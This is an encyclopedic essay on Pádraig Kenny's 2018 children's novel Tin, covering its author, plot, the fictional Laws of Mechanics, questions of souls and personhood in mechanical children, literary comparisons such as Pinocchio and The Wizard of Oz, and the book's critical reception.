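# Pádraig Kenny's novel "Tin" (2018): mechanical children, souls and the law

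## The author, the world of the book and the story

*Tin* (2018), by the Irish writer Pádraig Kenny, is a middle-grade novel (for readers aged about 8 to 12). It is set in an alternative 1930s England, where engineers build living machines, most of them shaped like children, and the law forbids giving them souls. The twelve-year-old hero, Christopher, believes he is a human orphan until an accident reveals that he is a machine with a soul. Strangers carry him off, and his friends, nearly all of them machines, go after him.

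### Kenny and the publication

Kenny comes from Newbridge in County Kildare. In an *Irish Times* article, *I'm grateful I grew up in a small town where nothing seemed to happen*, he attributes his career to boredom. Newbridge in the 1970s had a one-screen cinema, and he began writing stories because he had nothing better to do. He took a first-class master's degree in Anglo-Irish writing at Maynooth University. According to *Pádraig Kenny*, the author page of his publisher, Chicken House, he then taught English literature and creative writing, worked as a freelance arts journalist, and wrote drama and comedy for radio and screen. According to Scholastic Canada's *Books by Pádraig Kenny*, radio drama came first, and the papers he wrote for included the *Sunday Tribune* and the *Irish Examiner*. A later biography, Walker Books' *Pádraig Kenny*, adds a job as a librarian's assistant. *Tin* was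 his first novel.

Chicken House, a children's publisher in Frome, Somerset, released *Tin* in Britain on 1 February 2018, according to ReadingZone. The 352-page paperback had a cover by the illustrator Katie Hickey. The American edition, from Chicken House and Scholastic, followed on 26 March 2019. Chicken House has sold the rights in France, Italy, Poland, Russia, Turkey, China and Korea, among other places. The Catalan translation is titled *Ferralla*, which means scrap metal.

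### Mechanicals and Propers

In a review for the website The Bookbag, Louise Jones describes how the history of this England diverges from ours around the First World War (Jones, in *Tin by Padraig Kenny*). Mechanicals, machines that did useful jobs for people, were on the rise in those years. An ambitious engineer then saw a use for them in the war, which led to a tragedy and then to strict laws. By the time of the story, mechanicals are common, and people rent and buy them.

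Accounts differ slightly on when the story is set. The novelist Kelly McCaughrain places it just after the war (McCaughrain (2019), in *Tin by Padraig Kenny*), while the North American publisher's description, Scholastic Canada's *Tin*, places it in the 1930s. In either case, most of the adult characters would remember the war.

An engineer brings a mechanical to life with glyphs, which are magical signs, so the science in this science fiction is partly magic. In MRRL's *Tin*, a reviewer for a public library in Missouri enjoyed the machinery but could not quite accept that a character can work it by drawing a glyph in the air. The lawful way of using glyphs is called basic propulsion. A second method, refined propulsion, gives the mechanical a soul. The law forbids this method, and also forbids building mechanicals at adult human size or without a licence.

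A "mechanical" is a machine that is alive. The novel calls a human being a "Proper" and also uses the word as an adjective, as in proper children playing with mechanical ones. The word implies a soul as well as flesh and blood. Chicken House introduces Christopher as "Proper" and then explains that he is "a real boy with a real soul". Some English-speaking reviewers write "robot" instead of "mechanical". Antoni Herrero, whose review of the Catalan edition appears on Goodreads' *Tin* page, thinks "robot" fits poorly. The Catalan translation uses *ginys*, roughly "devices", which links the creatures to the *enginyers* who make them.

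### The scrapyard

Gregory Absalom is an unlicensed engineer, a tall, spidery man in a thin black coat who works out of a scrapyard. On his business card and in his sales patter, he promises machines "of varying sentience, variety and vivacity", but he has sold nothing but scarecrows for a long time. The last one walked out of its field and turned up three months later, ten miles away, face down in a river. McCaughrain notes that he is so bad at his trade that every one of his mechanical children has something wrong with it. They get by as a team and keep well clear of the Agency, the government body that enforces the laws.

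Jack, the most presentable of them, has red hair, a hard head and squeaky joints. *Tin by Padraig Kenny* (2018), a review on the blog Momo Time to Read, quotes the novel's descriptions of the others. Round Rob has an old cooking pot for a trunk and a head that keeps coming loose, and proper children can hire him to roll down hills at fêtes. Manda has a crooked grin, one eye larger than the other and one leg shorter. Gripper stands over eight feet tall, with a barrel chest, legs like tree trunks and huge clawed hands. The law rules out adult human size, but Gripper is larger than that.

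Two members of the household count as human when the book begins. Estelle Wilkins makes the skin that covers the mechanicals, a white mixture that takes on the colour of flesh. She is very good at it, and Library Girl (2018), in *Holiday Read #2*, describes her as an aspiring mechanic. Christopher is Absalom's assistant, and the mechanicals are his family now. He remembers only scraps of his life before the yard, including a mother and father. His strongest memory is of the fire that he believes left him an orphan.

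One Goodreads reader quotes a line from the novel that calls it noble "to create and to take care of precious things". Absalom builds the mechanical children, and Christopher's job is to oil their joints. When Christopher forgets, Jack covers for him, telling Absalom "He even checked me for loose rivets", although Jack is squeaking as he says it.

### The story

The book opens on a snowy night shortly before Christmas. Absalom has brought Christopher and Jack to Aylesbury, where he has heard of a likely customer. He has made Jack wear a brown wig because he thinks nobody buys redheads. Jack is secretly delighted at the prospect of a sale, but Christopher has a cold, sinking feeling in his chest.

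The customer is a Mr Chapman, whose only child, William, died six weeks earlier. Christopher did not know this and is furious, but Absalom puts a hand on his chest to stop him speaking up. On the doorstep, Jack dances a jig, does a cartwheel and a handstand, and correctly multiplies 395 by 672. Then Mrs Chapman comes to the door, hollow-eyed from lack of sleep, and Absalom tells her that Jack can be a worker, a friend or a companion. After a pause he adds, "a son". He talks of carols, oranges and Father Christmas, and is quoting his prices for rent or purchase when Jack steps up to her, smiles and says "Mummy?" Mr Chapman kicks Jack in the chest, sending him clattering into the snow, then pulls his wife inside and slams the door.

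In the Aylesbury scene, Absalom's swindle exploits grief. He announces himself as a maker of mechanicals and praises Jack as a "mechanical approximation of humanity". The Chapmans can see exactly what is on offer, and for a minute or so Mrs Chapman wants it anyway. The summary by the American bookshop Books of Wonder does not fit this scene. It says that Absalom sells to parents who lost children in the war and never lets on that the replacements are mechanical.

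Jack ruins the sale, but probably not on purpose, so *Tin by Padraig Kenny* also goes too far in saying that he sabotages it. Kenny has him smile "hopefully" before he speaks, and a boy who has looked forward to a buyer all evening has little reason to drive one off. Jack more likely means what he says, or at least would like to.

Kenny hides Christopher's own secret well in this chapter, and a first-time reader would have no reason to wonder what he is made of. The scene is told from Christopher's point of view, with his burning cheeks and his heart that "lurched" at the look in Mrs Chapman's eyes. He is ashamed of the business, but Absalom, the only undoubted human of the three, is not.

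Christopher is hit by a car while running to save one of his mechanical friends from it. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of *Tin*, this is how he discovers that he is a mechanical himself, and clearly one with a soul, which makes him about as illegal as a mechanical can be. One reader on Goodreads says that Absalom had known and kept quiet. Almost all Christopher had of his past was the fire and his lost parents, and he can no longer be sure what they were.

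Two men soon come to the scrapyard and take him away. Their names are Reeves and Dunlop, and they give themselves out as officers of the Agency. *Publishers Weekly*, whose review appears on Apple Books' *Tin* page, calls them sadistic henchmen. Their employer is in fact Richard Blake, an engineer with a private interest in Christopher. (The Books of Wonder summary makes them real government agents under Blake's command, but the fuller plot account from MRRL is clear that the Agency did not take him, and Kirkus Reviews also has the men only "purporting" to come from it.)

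The story then alternates between Christopher in captivity and his friends on the road. Jack, Round Rob, Manda, Gripper and Estelle set out to find Christopher's maker, hoping he can help them get Christopher back. Several reviewers were reminded of *The Wizard of Oz*, and the likeness is close, since in both stories a girl leads a band of not-quite-human companions to a great man who lives shut away from the world. Library Girl casts Estelle as Dorothy.

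Philip Cormier is the most famous engineer in the country, but he is now disgraced and gave up his work after an accident. The friends find him living as a recluse in a closed-off town of mechanicals, according to School Library Journal's *Tin* review, and he is their only hope of a rescue. *Publishers Weekly* calls him "peevish", and a ten-year-old reviewer on Goodreads lists him among the "extremely grumpy, stubborn people (or mechanicals)" in the book.

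Cormier made Christopher, as Kirkus Reviews puts it, "to fill a void in his own family". On the doorstep in Aylesbury, Absalom was offering the Chapmans a crude version of the same thing, using sales talk to sell them a squeaking mechanical boy in a wig for whatever was missing at home. Cormier was the best engineer in the country and was willing to break the most serious of the laws, and the boy he made was so convincing that Christopher himself believed he was human.

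Blake's motive also comes from his family. MRRL reports that his father, an engineer, died in the same accident that ended Cormier's career, and that Blake means to finish his father's work whatever the consequences. The publisher's description on Scholastic Canada's page mentions a "dark experiment that ended in disaster many years before", which is very probably the same event. To finish the work, Blake needs the secret of how Christopher works, and he is prepared to take him apart to get it. Christopher differs from a lawful mechanical in having a soul, so the secret is presumably refined propulsion, though it is unclear how dismantling him would reveal anything about souls.

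One engineer made Christopher to fill the gap left by another person, and the other would destroy him to complete a dead man's project. Jack and his companions want Christopher back because he is their friend, and they went looking for him after learning that he was not the human boy they had taken him for.

The last part of the book is darker than its cover suggests. Mechanicals fight and are injured, and some lose limbs, so School Library Journal suggests that these scenes may best suit mature readers. One of the mechanicals dies. The MRRL reviewer, who does not name the victim, calls the death a murder and found it "heartbreaking and horrifying". Because a machine cannot be murdered, the word implies that the reviewer had stopped thinking of the mechanicals as equipment.

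An adult reader on Goodreads thought Blake's fate was the most traumatising he had seen a villain meet in a children's book in a long time. He compared it to Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a vengeful computer leaves its last human victim alive in a shapeless body without a mouth.

The friends fare better. School Library Journal reports that the ending is happy, though there is grief in it. The young characters come through their sorrow and find a home and security together.

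## What the law forbids, and what makes someone a person

Kenny prints the four Laws of Mechanics on their own page before the first chapter, so readers learn what is illegal before they meet any mechanicals. Reviewers tend to list fewer. Jones, for example, gives the rules on licences, size and souls but leaves out the one on method.

### The four laws

The first law allows only "licensed and registered engineers" to animate mechanicals. Absalom has no licence, so he broke this law each time he brought one to life, however well or badly he made it.

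The second law forbids anyone to "confer life and sentience" on raw material with the "standard agreed dimensions of an adult or 'proper' human being". The wording is odd because a human child is also a Proper, so on a strict reading the usual child-sized mechanicals would be illegal. Presumably the lawmakers considered adults the standard human beings and thought children fell short of that standard.

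Gripper is over eight feet tall and has claws. If the size law allows only child-sized mechanicals, as Jones puts it, he is plainly illegal. Under the wording that Kenny prints, he is arguably legal, because he doesn't match any agreed standard for an adult human being. A law that bans a machine the size of an ordinary adult but permits Gripper can't have much to do with safety. It makes more sense as a ban on machines that could pass for adults, though it would still allow a boy-sized machine to pass for a boy, as Christopher did.

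The third law requires engineers to use "basic propulsion and the mechanism of glyphs", and the fourth strictly forbids refined propulsion, "otherwise known as 'ensoulment'". The third law does more than repeat the ban on souls, because it also rules out any new technique an engineer might invent.

Kenny puts the word "life" in inverted commas only in the rule on method, which describes a lawful mechanical. The bans on adult size and on ensoulment use the word without them, as if only an unlawful mechanical were really alive. This could be an accident, but it suits a country where people talk to mechanicals and also rent them by the week.

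The four laws contain no penalties. They also do not settle what should happen to a mechanical whose maker has broken them, which is the most important question for Christopher.

### Glyphs and refined propulsion

According to *Publishers Weekly*, glyphs confer sentience, the capacity to be aware and to feel. Sara Keating, in the Irish Times' *Odd things afoot in children's fiction*, calls the country "a world of sentient mechanicals" and says Absalom animates his pieces of junk by the lawful method. His offence is that he has no licence. Nothing suggests that he has ever given anything a soul, and his scarecrows make it hard to believe that he could.

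It is much less clear how refined propulsion works, or whether it also needs glyphs. Herrero's Goodreads review describes it only as a very sophisticated mechanism. Kirkus Reviews complained of "pseudoscientific terminology", and the two names do make souls sound like a matter of engines and fuel.

They do, however, distinguish sentience from having a soul, which many people outside the novel would not do. It is legal to build a machine that is aware of the snow and minds being kicked, but illegal to build one with a soul. Engineers in this England are able to give a machine either.

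Under the ban, whether a mechanical has a soul also depends on the engineer's method. In law, ensouling a mechanical means only using refined propulsion on it. Absalom used basic propulsion on Jack, so officials can conclude that Jack has no soul without examining him.

### A bonfire and a war

Besides the wartime disaster that Jones describes, the laws have an older origin in the work of an engineer called Runcible. Herrero calls him the first great engineer and credits him with inventing this whole society. In *Tin by Pádraig Kenny*, a review on the reading site The StoryGraph, bigbeardedbookseller writes that Runcible's first creation ended up on a bonfire because people were afraid of it. He kept making better ones, but people were still afraid, and the rules were introduced to make mechanicals acceptable.

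The account of the burning comes only from that review, which calls Runcible Geppetto and his creation Pinocchio. Herrero writes about Runcible but doesn't mention a fire. The episode may well be in the novel as described, but the details are uncertain.

Both accounts could be true, though they suggest different purposes for the laws. After a military disaster, one would expect a rule against arming mechanicals, but none of the four laws forbids that. The bonfire may explain the ban on souls better than the war does, because the ban looks more like a concession to frightened people, who could tolerate a clever machine as long as nobody claimed it was their equal.

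But Blake needs Christopher's secret to finish his father's work, so the father's project probably involved souls too. Jones does not name the engineer who took mechanicals to war. If that engineer was Blake's father, which is only a guess, the ban on ensoulment was a direct response to what went wrong.

### Rules for the maker

Kirkus Reviews introduces the novel as a middle-grade twist on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, set the laws out in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws. In Asimov's stories, the manufacturer builds the laws into the robot's brain.

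Kenny's four Laws of Mechanics differ from Asimov's laws more than the word "twist" suggests, because they bind the engineer rather than the robot. All four are about how someone makes a mechanical, so the mechanical itself cannot break them. None of them requires it to obey anyone or to refrain from hurting people.

Asimov's rules would probably prevent the rescue of Christopher. Absalom could order Jack and the others to stay in the yard, and they would have to obey. Asimov makes an exception where a human being is in danger, but it would probably not cover Christopher, who is a mechanical. Kenny's laws leave the mechanicals free to attempt the rescue, perhaps because nobody who drafted them imagined that a mechanical would have plans of its own.

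BooksForTopics' *Blog: TIN*, a recommendation for teachers of nine- to eleven-year-olds, uses the novel to ask whether a mechanical being has rights, whether robots should be able to harm people, and whether brilliant engineers need a common set of ethics. Asimov's laws answer the question about harm. The laws in Kenny's novel go some way towards a code for engineers, but they cover only the creation of a mechanical and not its care after it wakes up, although the novel has a line about the nobility of creating precious things and taking care of them.

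### Who may be owned

Absalom offers Jack for rent or purchase, and Round Rob is available for rolling down hills. The blurb of the Catalan edition, on Schweitzer Online's *Ferralla* page, describes the robots as part of society, carrying out whatever tasks humans assign to them. The characters don't need to state a theory to live like this, but the practice implies one, which might be that a person is a being with a soul. On this theory, an ordinary mechanical has no soul and so is not a person, and its owner may sell it, hire it out or take it apart.

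The last step is weaker than it looks, because a creature that isn't a person may still have a claim not to suffer. In the real England of the 1930s, the Protection of Animals Act 1911 made it a crime to kick an animal cruelly. The Laws of Mechanics use the word "sentience" but give a mechanical less protection than a horse had. When Mr Chapman kicks Jack in the chest, he breaks none of the four laws and has at most damaged Absalom's stock.

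Christopher poses a different problem for the theory. He has a soul, so by the society's own standard he is a person and nobody may own him, yet in practice he is condemned for having one. Keating writes that after the accident "his very existence is deemed illegal". But the ban applies to what an engineer does. If Cormier broke it, Cormier is the offender, and Christopher is at most the evidence. Seizing the boy treats him as contraband. Reeves and Dunlop are impostors, but their trick could hardly work unless people expected the Agency to take such children away.

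Nothing inside Christopher changed when the car hit him, but the accident revealed that he had been made. Before it, he had a job and a family of friends, and everyone, including Christopher himself, called him Proper. They went by his skin, speech, memories and temper, and assumed he had a soul. If learning how he came into the world is enough to make him illegal, then people were never really judging him by his soul.

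If Absalom knew the truth about Christopher all along, he may have kept him as an assistant, while trying to sell Jack, out of some respect for a soul. More likely, he was being careful, since he could hardly offer Christopher for sale without showing a customer a highly illegal machine.

A country could have either a cynical or a kinder reason to forbid souls. The cynical reason is that a trade in mechanicals depends on their not being persons. If Jack had a legal soul, renting him out would be close to slavery, and the ban prevents that question from coming up. The kinder reason is that nobody should be able to manufacture a person to order, as Cormier did when he built a boy to fill a gap in his family. That boy ended up in a scrapyard, believing his parents had died in a fire. Both reasons fit the wording of the law, but the kinder one would be easier to believe if the law made some provision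 for an ensouled child once he existed.

### What the others lack

The claim that ordinary mechanicals have no soul is harder to test, because Christopher's friends behave so well. They put themselves in danger for him, and School Library Journal notes that they have sorrow of their own to overcome.

Pippa McGeoch, a consultant at the teaching company The Literacy Tree, says in *March Literature Review* (2018) that the mechanicals can think but cannot feel, and that they regard Christopher and Estelle as Proper because those two have feelings. She writes that the mechanicals think and behave in a kind way "even if they cannot feel kindness".

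This is a serious possibility, though the first chapter makes it hard to believe. If it were true, the friends would be more remarkable, since they would be crossing the country for Christopher without the affection that would move a human being to do it. In that chapter, however, Jack tilts his head "just as Absalom had taught him" when he steps up to Mr Chapman, but has "a look of genuine sincerity" when he walks towards Mrs Chapman a minute later. Kenny would have little reason to contrast a rehearsed look with a sincere one if Jack had nothing to be sincere about. A machine that only imitated pleasure would also have no need to hide its delight at being sold, as Jack does on the way to Aylesbury until Christopher catches him grinning.

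The reader sees all this through Christopher, who is fond of Jack and may be reading too much into a grin. The same doubt applies equally to human beings, whose feelings other people also read from their faces. McGeoch herself writes that Rob "longs for" respectable eyebrows, and it is hard to long for something without feeling anything. She also mentions a character, whom she does not name, who makes the ultimate sacrifice out of love. If that character is one of the mechanicals, the sacrifice is very hard to reconcile with her account.

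### Whether the soul matters

The novel allows at least two interpretations. In one, Christopher is human because he has the soul described in the publisher's blurb, even though his body turns out to be a machine. His friends are lovable, but on this view they are a different kind of thing from him.

On the other interpretation, the friends show that a person does not need a soul. They do everything for Christopher that one could ask of a good human friend, and the legal view of their insides does not change that. *Tin by Pádraig Kenny* (2018), a review on the blog The Whispering of the Pages, is closer to this interpretation. The reviewer reads the book as exploring "what makes someone a person" and family without blood ties, since the mechanicals are Christopher's family and he is theirs.

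A third view is that the soul does matter and the mechanicals have souls too. The law assumes that basic propulsion never produces a soul, but this may be false. The children's novelist Sinéad O'Hart, reviewing *Tin* on Goodreads, says that it explores what makes us human and adds, "can we really be sure?" If courage and love are signs of a soul, the evidence for Jack's is about as good as the evidence for Christopher's. On this view, the society's definition of a person could stand, but the society would be wrong about who meets it.

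The obvious objection to playing down the soul is that the plot depends on it. Blake kidnaps Christopher rather than Jack because Christopher has something ordinary mechanicals lack. Souls are real in this world and have effects, so a reader who dismisses them is ignoring what Kenny wrote.

Even if all of that is true, the soul need not be the reason to treat Christopher well. Blake values it only as a trade secret, and Christopher's friends would still have gone after him if the accident had shown him to be an ordinary mechanical.

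The objection still has some force. Kenny could have written a book in which a boy who believes he is human learns that he is a mechanical like Jack, with no soul. Readers would then have had to decide whether to care about the hero in the same way. That decision is easier because Christopher has a soul, and the harder question of how much to care about a character without one arises only with Jack, Rob, Manda and Gripper. On balance, the second interpretation fits the friends' conduct better than the first, but this is a judgement about which view the novel presents sympathetically, and the law in the story never supports that interpretation.

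### Wooden boys and tin men

Chicken House pitched the book as "Pinocchio meets The Wizard of Oz with a hint of Northern Lights". In Philip Pullman's *Northern Lights* (1995), people's souls walk beside them as animals, and the authorities secretly cut children away from theirs. Blake plans something similar for Christopher. LoveReading4Kids, a British children's bookseller, adds "a touch of Philip K. Dick". Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) is perhaps the closest match for the accident in *Tin*, since it includes a woman who takes a test and turns out to be an android. Dick's androids fail the test because they lack empathy, but Kenny's mechanicals would presumably pass it.

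Christopher's story reverses Pinocchio's. In Carlo Collodi's Italian novel of 1883, Pinocchio knows that he is made of wood and wants to become a boy. He becomes one as a reward for good behaviour, and on the last pages he looks at his old wooden body slumped against a chair and thinks how silly he used to be. Christopher starts out as a boy and learns that an engineer built him. He has no earlier body to look back on, and the people he loves best are still made of metal. Other people can also withdraw his status as a human.

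Christopher's friends are closer to Pinocchio than he is. According to the publisher's description on Scholastic Canada's page, they "want nothing more than to feel human". Guillermo del Toro, whose film of *Pinocchio* came out four years after *Tin*, said in an interview broadcast by the American public radio station WFAE (2022) that the seed of the human soul lies in choice, and he called disobedience "the beginning of self". The friends would do well by that standard. On the first page, Jack lies to Absalom about the oiling to protect Christopher.

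*Tin* owes more to *The Wizard of Oz* than the shape of its journey. Bigbeardedbookseller lists a grumpy wizard, an evil witch, someone longing for home and a band of friends, each on a journey of discovery. In L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel, the Scarecrow, the Tin Woodman and the Lion ask for brains, a heart and courage, though they have already shown all three on the road. The Wizard is a fraud, and gives the Woodman a silk heart stuffed with sawdust. If *Tin* follows this pattern, its mechanicals have had what matters from the start, which supports the view that they don't need refined propulsion to be persons.

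Baum's Woodman is also a sort of Christopher in reverse. He was born flesh, and a tinsmith replaced him limb by limb after accidents with an enchanted axe, until none of the old body was left. Nobody in Oz thinks he has stopped being a person. Kenny changes the Wizard more than he changes the Woodman, because Cormier is not a fraud and really has given a machine a soul. When the mechanicals finally reach him, they want his help getting Christopher back.

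## How the book was received

*Tin* did well with booksellers and most reviewers, and nearly all of them liked the mechanicals. It had reached two Irish shortlists by spring 2019. The sharpest criticism came from the United States, where the book appeared a year later than in Britain.

### A bookshop, two shortlists and a nomination

Waterstones, Britain's largest bookshop chain, made *Tin* its Children's Book of the Month, according to Macmillan, which later published Kenny. The month was almost certainly February 2018, when the novel came out. On 4 February a Goodreads reader, apparently a bookseller, reported starting it because it was "our children's book of the month" and sobbing in a chair hours later. Branches built window displays around the book, and Waterstones collected photographs of them online, according to Momo Time to Read. Shops make such selections to sell books, but this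 one put a first novel in front of many customers.

Later that year *Tin* was one of six books shortlisted for Children's Book of the Year (Senior) at the Irish Book Awards, which the Irish postal service, An Post, sponsors. The shortlist, in Waking Brain Cells' *2018 An Post Irish Book Award Nominees* (2018), also included a book by Eoin Colfer, who wrote *Artemis Fowl* and whose praise the publishers use to advertise *Tin*. The prize went to *Blazing a Trail*, a book by Sarah Webb and Lauren O'Neill about Irish women who changed the world (An Post, 2018).

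Chicken House also correctly lists a nomination for the 2019 Carnegie Medal, the leading British prize for children's writing. For many prizes the nominees are the finalists, but a Carnegie nomination only enters a book in the competition. A book needs one proposal, from a member of CILIP, the librarians' association that runs the medal, or from one of seven outside bodies such as the reading charity BookTrust. CILIP's published list of nominations for 2019 had 137 books, three of them from Chicken House.

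Fourteen children's and youth librarians then read all the nominated books and chose a longlist of 20. *Tin* was not on the longlist, which CILIP (2019) announced in February, or on the shortlist of eight that CILIP (2019) drew from it a month later. The nomination shows that at least one librarian or outside body thought the book outstanding, and that the judges read it.

A place on the 2019 shortlist of Children's Books Ireland, a national organisation for children's reading, is probably a better distinction. The organisation announced the ten titles in Belfast on 11 March, according to Fallen Star Stories' *CBI Book of the Year 2019 Shortlist Announced* (2019). They ranged from picture books to teenage fiction, according to Holtz's *CBI Children's Book of The Year 2019 Shortlist Announced* (2019), so *Tin* was not competing only with other adventure stories. The judges read everything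 that publishers submit, which came to 98 books for the following year's awards, according to The Irish Times' *Ten best Irish children's books of 2019 revealed*. If the 2019 field was about the same size, roughly one in ten submitted books made the shortlist.

Four days before that announcement, McCaughrain published a review of *Tin* in which she said it was already on the shortlists for "a truckload of awards". Her own novel, *Flying Tips for Flightless Birds*, was also among the ten, and the Irish Times lists it as a past winner. It had also been one of the 137 Carnegie nominees and, like *Tin*, had missed the longlist, so the Irish and British judges apparently had different tastes.

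"Truckload" seems exaggerated, although there may have been smaller prizes that Kenny's publishers do not list. One Goodreads reader mentions the Red Dot awards, which international school libraries in Singapore run. Kenny's Goodreads biography lists no win for *Tin*, but it records that two of his later novels won the Children's Books Ireland Honour Award for Fiction, in 2021 and 2022.

### Lines from the newspapers

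Publishers and booksellers quote praise for the book from the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph*, the *Times Literary Supplement* and the *Irish Independent*. They chose these quotations to sell the book, so any doubts the critics had would not appear in them.

Some of the review quotations used to sell the book have visibly been shortened. The bookseller World of Books and Scholastic Canada both quote the *Guardian*, starting with the same words about empathy, anger, sorrow and love. World of Books includes the description of *Tin* as "a robot story squarely focused on what it means to be human", while Scholastic Canada leaves out some text before "a superlative debut". Scholastic Canada also quotes the *Telegraph* calling Kenny "a thrilling writer who knows how to chill his reader". World of Books uses nearly the same sentence to advertise a different novel, *The Monsters of Rookhaven*, without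 mentioning *Tin*.

The *Times Literary Supplement* thought Kenny was good at humour that children enjoy and called his characterisation "a particular strength". The *Irish Independent* called the mechanicals "as carefully crafted as the plot".

Full British reviews are also favourable. Andrea Reece made *Tin* the Debut of the Month for March 2018 at LoveReading4Kids and described the mechanicals as among "the warmest and most real characters you will ever meet in fiction". Jones found no fault with the book. But a bookseller such as LoveReading4Kids has little reason to run a bad review, and Jones thanks the publisher for her copy.

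Ordinary readers were a little less enthusiastic. The book's 1,152 ratings on Goodreads average about 3.75 out of 5. About 63 per cent are four or five stars, and 9 per cent are one or two.

### Three American reviews

The three main American trade reviews of 2019 reached different verdicts. School Library Journal, which advises librarians on what to buy, gave *Tin* a star, its mark for outstanding books. It recommended the novel for grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14), compared its "underlying sadness" to that of Lauren DeStefano's middle-grade novels, and thought it an excellent choice for book discussions.

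*Publishers Weekly* called *Tin* a "spirited yet flawed debut". The reviewer enjoyed the characters and the metaphysical questions but objected to the worldbuilding, the changes of viewpoint and the lack of diversity. *Kirkus Reviews* was the least favourable. It said the prose needed "some tightening and oiling", but concluded that young science-fiction fans would appreciate the story "despite its malfunctions".

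The reviewers did agree about the mechanicals, whom the first called "likeable", the second "lovable" and the third "endearing". They disagreed about how much else the book needed to get right. A librarian choosing a book for twelve-year-olds to argue over may reasonably forgive some loose prose.

### Rights and readers abroad

Chicken House has sold translation rights in nine languages, including Catalan and Spanish. It sold the Chinese rights separately in China and Taiwan, and the Spanish rights cover the whole world. There were also separate audio deals for Britain and the United States.

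French readers were reviewing the book on Goodreads by the spring of 2019, and Herrero reviewed the Catalan edition that July. Several of the French readers loved it. Other readers abroad thought Kenny had left things out, which was also one of the main complaints in English-language reviews.

### Viewpoints and action

Kirkus Reviews complained that the alternating points of view "bounce around confusingly", and *Publishers Weekly* thought the shifts too frequent.

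A ten-year-old whose school writing club studied the novel disagreed, and loved the switching between Jack and Christopher because "you had to keep reading to find out what happened next". Four children from the club posted enthusiastic reviews on Goodreads in December 2018. Their praise deserves somewhat less weight because one of them admires Kenny's "authorial techniques", which sounds like a phrase learned in class. But the remark about switching is specific, and it describes the purpose of alternating chapters.

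The same child's review also partly supports Kirkus Reviews. The child writes that nearly everyone reading the book thought at first that Absalom was the main character, because the opening talks about him so much. These readers were unsure whose story it was even before the book added more viewpoints.

Kirkus Reviews also found the action hard to follow, and thought that this and the technical vocabulary "blunt the emotional stakes". Jones found the action breathtaking and the pace perfect. Galleane, a French blogger, thought the action was sometimes too brief and went too directly to the essentials.

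Jones and John Millen of Hong Kong's *Young Post* both wanted a film of the book, though Millen wondered whether one might spoil it. A Goodreads reader found it "disconcerting" that Kenny seemed to have written with a screenplay in mind. If he did, that might explain some of the trouble with the action, because a fight among half a dozen characters is easier to follow on screen.

Many readers cried over the book. McCaughrain did so at work, and Jones challenged anyone to finish it without a box of tissues. But Kirkus Reviews may be right that the side characters are more moving than the main quest. Matt Davies, who reviews children's books on his own site, never became attached to Christopher. Bigbeardedbookseller's glowing review ends with the words "Round Rob", the name of the mechanical made from a cooking pot.

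### How much world the story needs

*Publishers Weekly* called the worldbuilding "anemic". Davies also found the world undeveloped, which bothered him enough that he put off his review for a couple of weeks and then asked a child's opinion. The child thought the setting was well made but that there were too many characters, and preferred Peter Bunzl's *Cogheart* books, which are also about mechanical people.

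Other adults agreed with the child. Bigbeardedbookseller praised some of the "best described locations ever" and hoped for more books in the same universe. BooksForTopics' *Recommended children's booklists sorted by age or topic* praised the world most, calling it "beguiling".

Herrero and McCaughrain describe much the same book but judge it differently. Herrero argues that a society with so few limits on its engineers gave Kenny the chance to build something visually dazzling, worthy of fantasy writers such as China Miéville or Tim Powers. In his view, Kenny passes up that chance to concentrate on the feelings of characters who are too stiff to justify the attention. McCaughrain is glad that the history and the worldbuilding "don't take over the story", and finds the characters real from the start.

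The novel's world needs less detail if its characters are good enough, and most reviewers thought they were. Critics of the worldbuilding still have a point about ensoulment, which is very important to the plot but remains vague.

### An all-white cast

Kirkus Reviews has for some years noted the race of characters in children's books. Its reviewer concluded that the human characters in *Tin* all seem to be white, citing Estelle's skin mixture for the machines, which is white and develops "a fleshy pallor", so the machines also look like white children.

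*Publishers Weekly* argued that "a dearth of diversity undermines a condemnation of imperialism" as well as the theme of found family. The reviewer gives no examples, but presumably means that a novel attacking the use of living beings as tools weakens its case by leaving out the people the real British Empire treated that way. A family of outcasts would also be a weaker example of acceptance if all its members were the same colour.

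Jones, McCaughrain and Reece do not mention race or empire. O'Hart, who took the book's politics seriously, wrote about war and "the morality of genius". *Publishers Weekly* may have seen a theme that the others missed, or it may have exaggerated a small one.

Most people in 1930s England were white, but this is a weak defence of Kenny, because London and Liverpool had Black and Asian communities and a writer who can put living machines in Aylesbury is free to include them. A better defence is that the mechanicals stand for people whom a society exploits and despises, as robots do in many stories. But this device lets a book condemn oppression without showing anyone whom England actually oppressed, which is close to what *Publishers Weekly* objected to. The criticism seems fair, though it does not spoil the friendship at the centre of the story.

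A Goodreads reader made a related complaint that the characters were types, and wanted Estelle to be more than "the smoldering resentful female". A StoryGraph reader picked out a sentence about Estelle as a favourite: "This single-minded intensity was Estelle's version of happiness." The reader recognised themselves in this description of someone who loves her work.

### Damaged machines and the right age

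*School Library Journal* gave the book a starred review but warned about dismembered mechanicals. It recommended the novel for slightly older readers than *Kirkus Reviews* and *Publishers Weekly* did, which both gave the age range as 8 to 12 and did not mention the injuries. McCaughrain suggested upper middle grade or younger teenagers. A Goodreads reader who noted the fighting and Christopher's memories of the fire suggested ages 10 to 14.

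Children of about ten seem to have coped with the book's dark content. One Goodreads reader picked it up because her mother had just read it to a Year 6 class (ages 10 to 11). This reader, who usually reads adult fantasy, was pleased to find it darker than she expected.

### How philosophical it is

School Library Journal wrote that *Tin* "explores complex questions about the nature of a soul and emotions". BooksForTopics called it philosophical, and *Publishers Weekly* thought its questions timely in an age of debate about AI. The StoryGraph reader who admired the line about Estelle was surprised to find "not a lot of philosophical fodder" for a book with such a demanding vocabulary. The comparison this reader chose was Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot* (2016), a gentler story about a robot among animals. (The same review is on Goodreads, word for word, so it counts once.)

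Galleane had also expected more and better treatment of the question of humanity, and another Goodreads reader thought the book only "briefly engaged with" its themes.

The reviewers who found depth in the book mostly name the questions it raises. None describes a character's argument about souls or an answer the book reaches. Some of their wording may come from the publisher. According to the blurb, Christopher will discover "what it means to be human", and the same phrase appears in the quoted lines from the *Guardian* and *The Bookseller*, and nearly word for word in McCaughrain's review.

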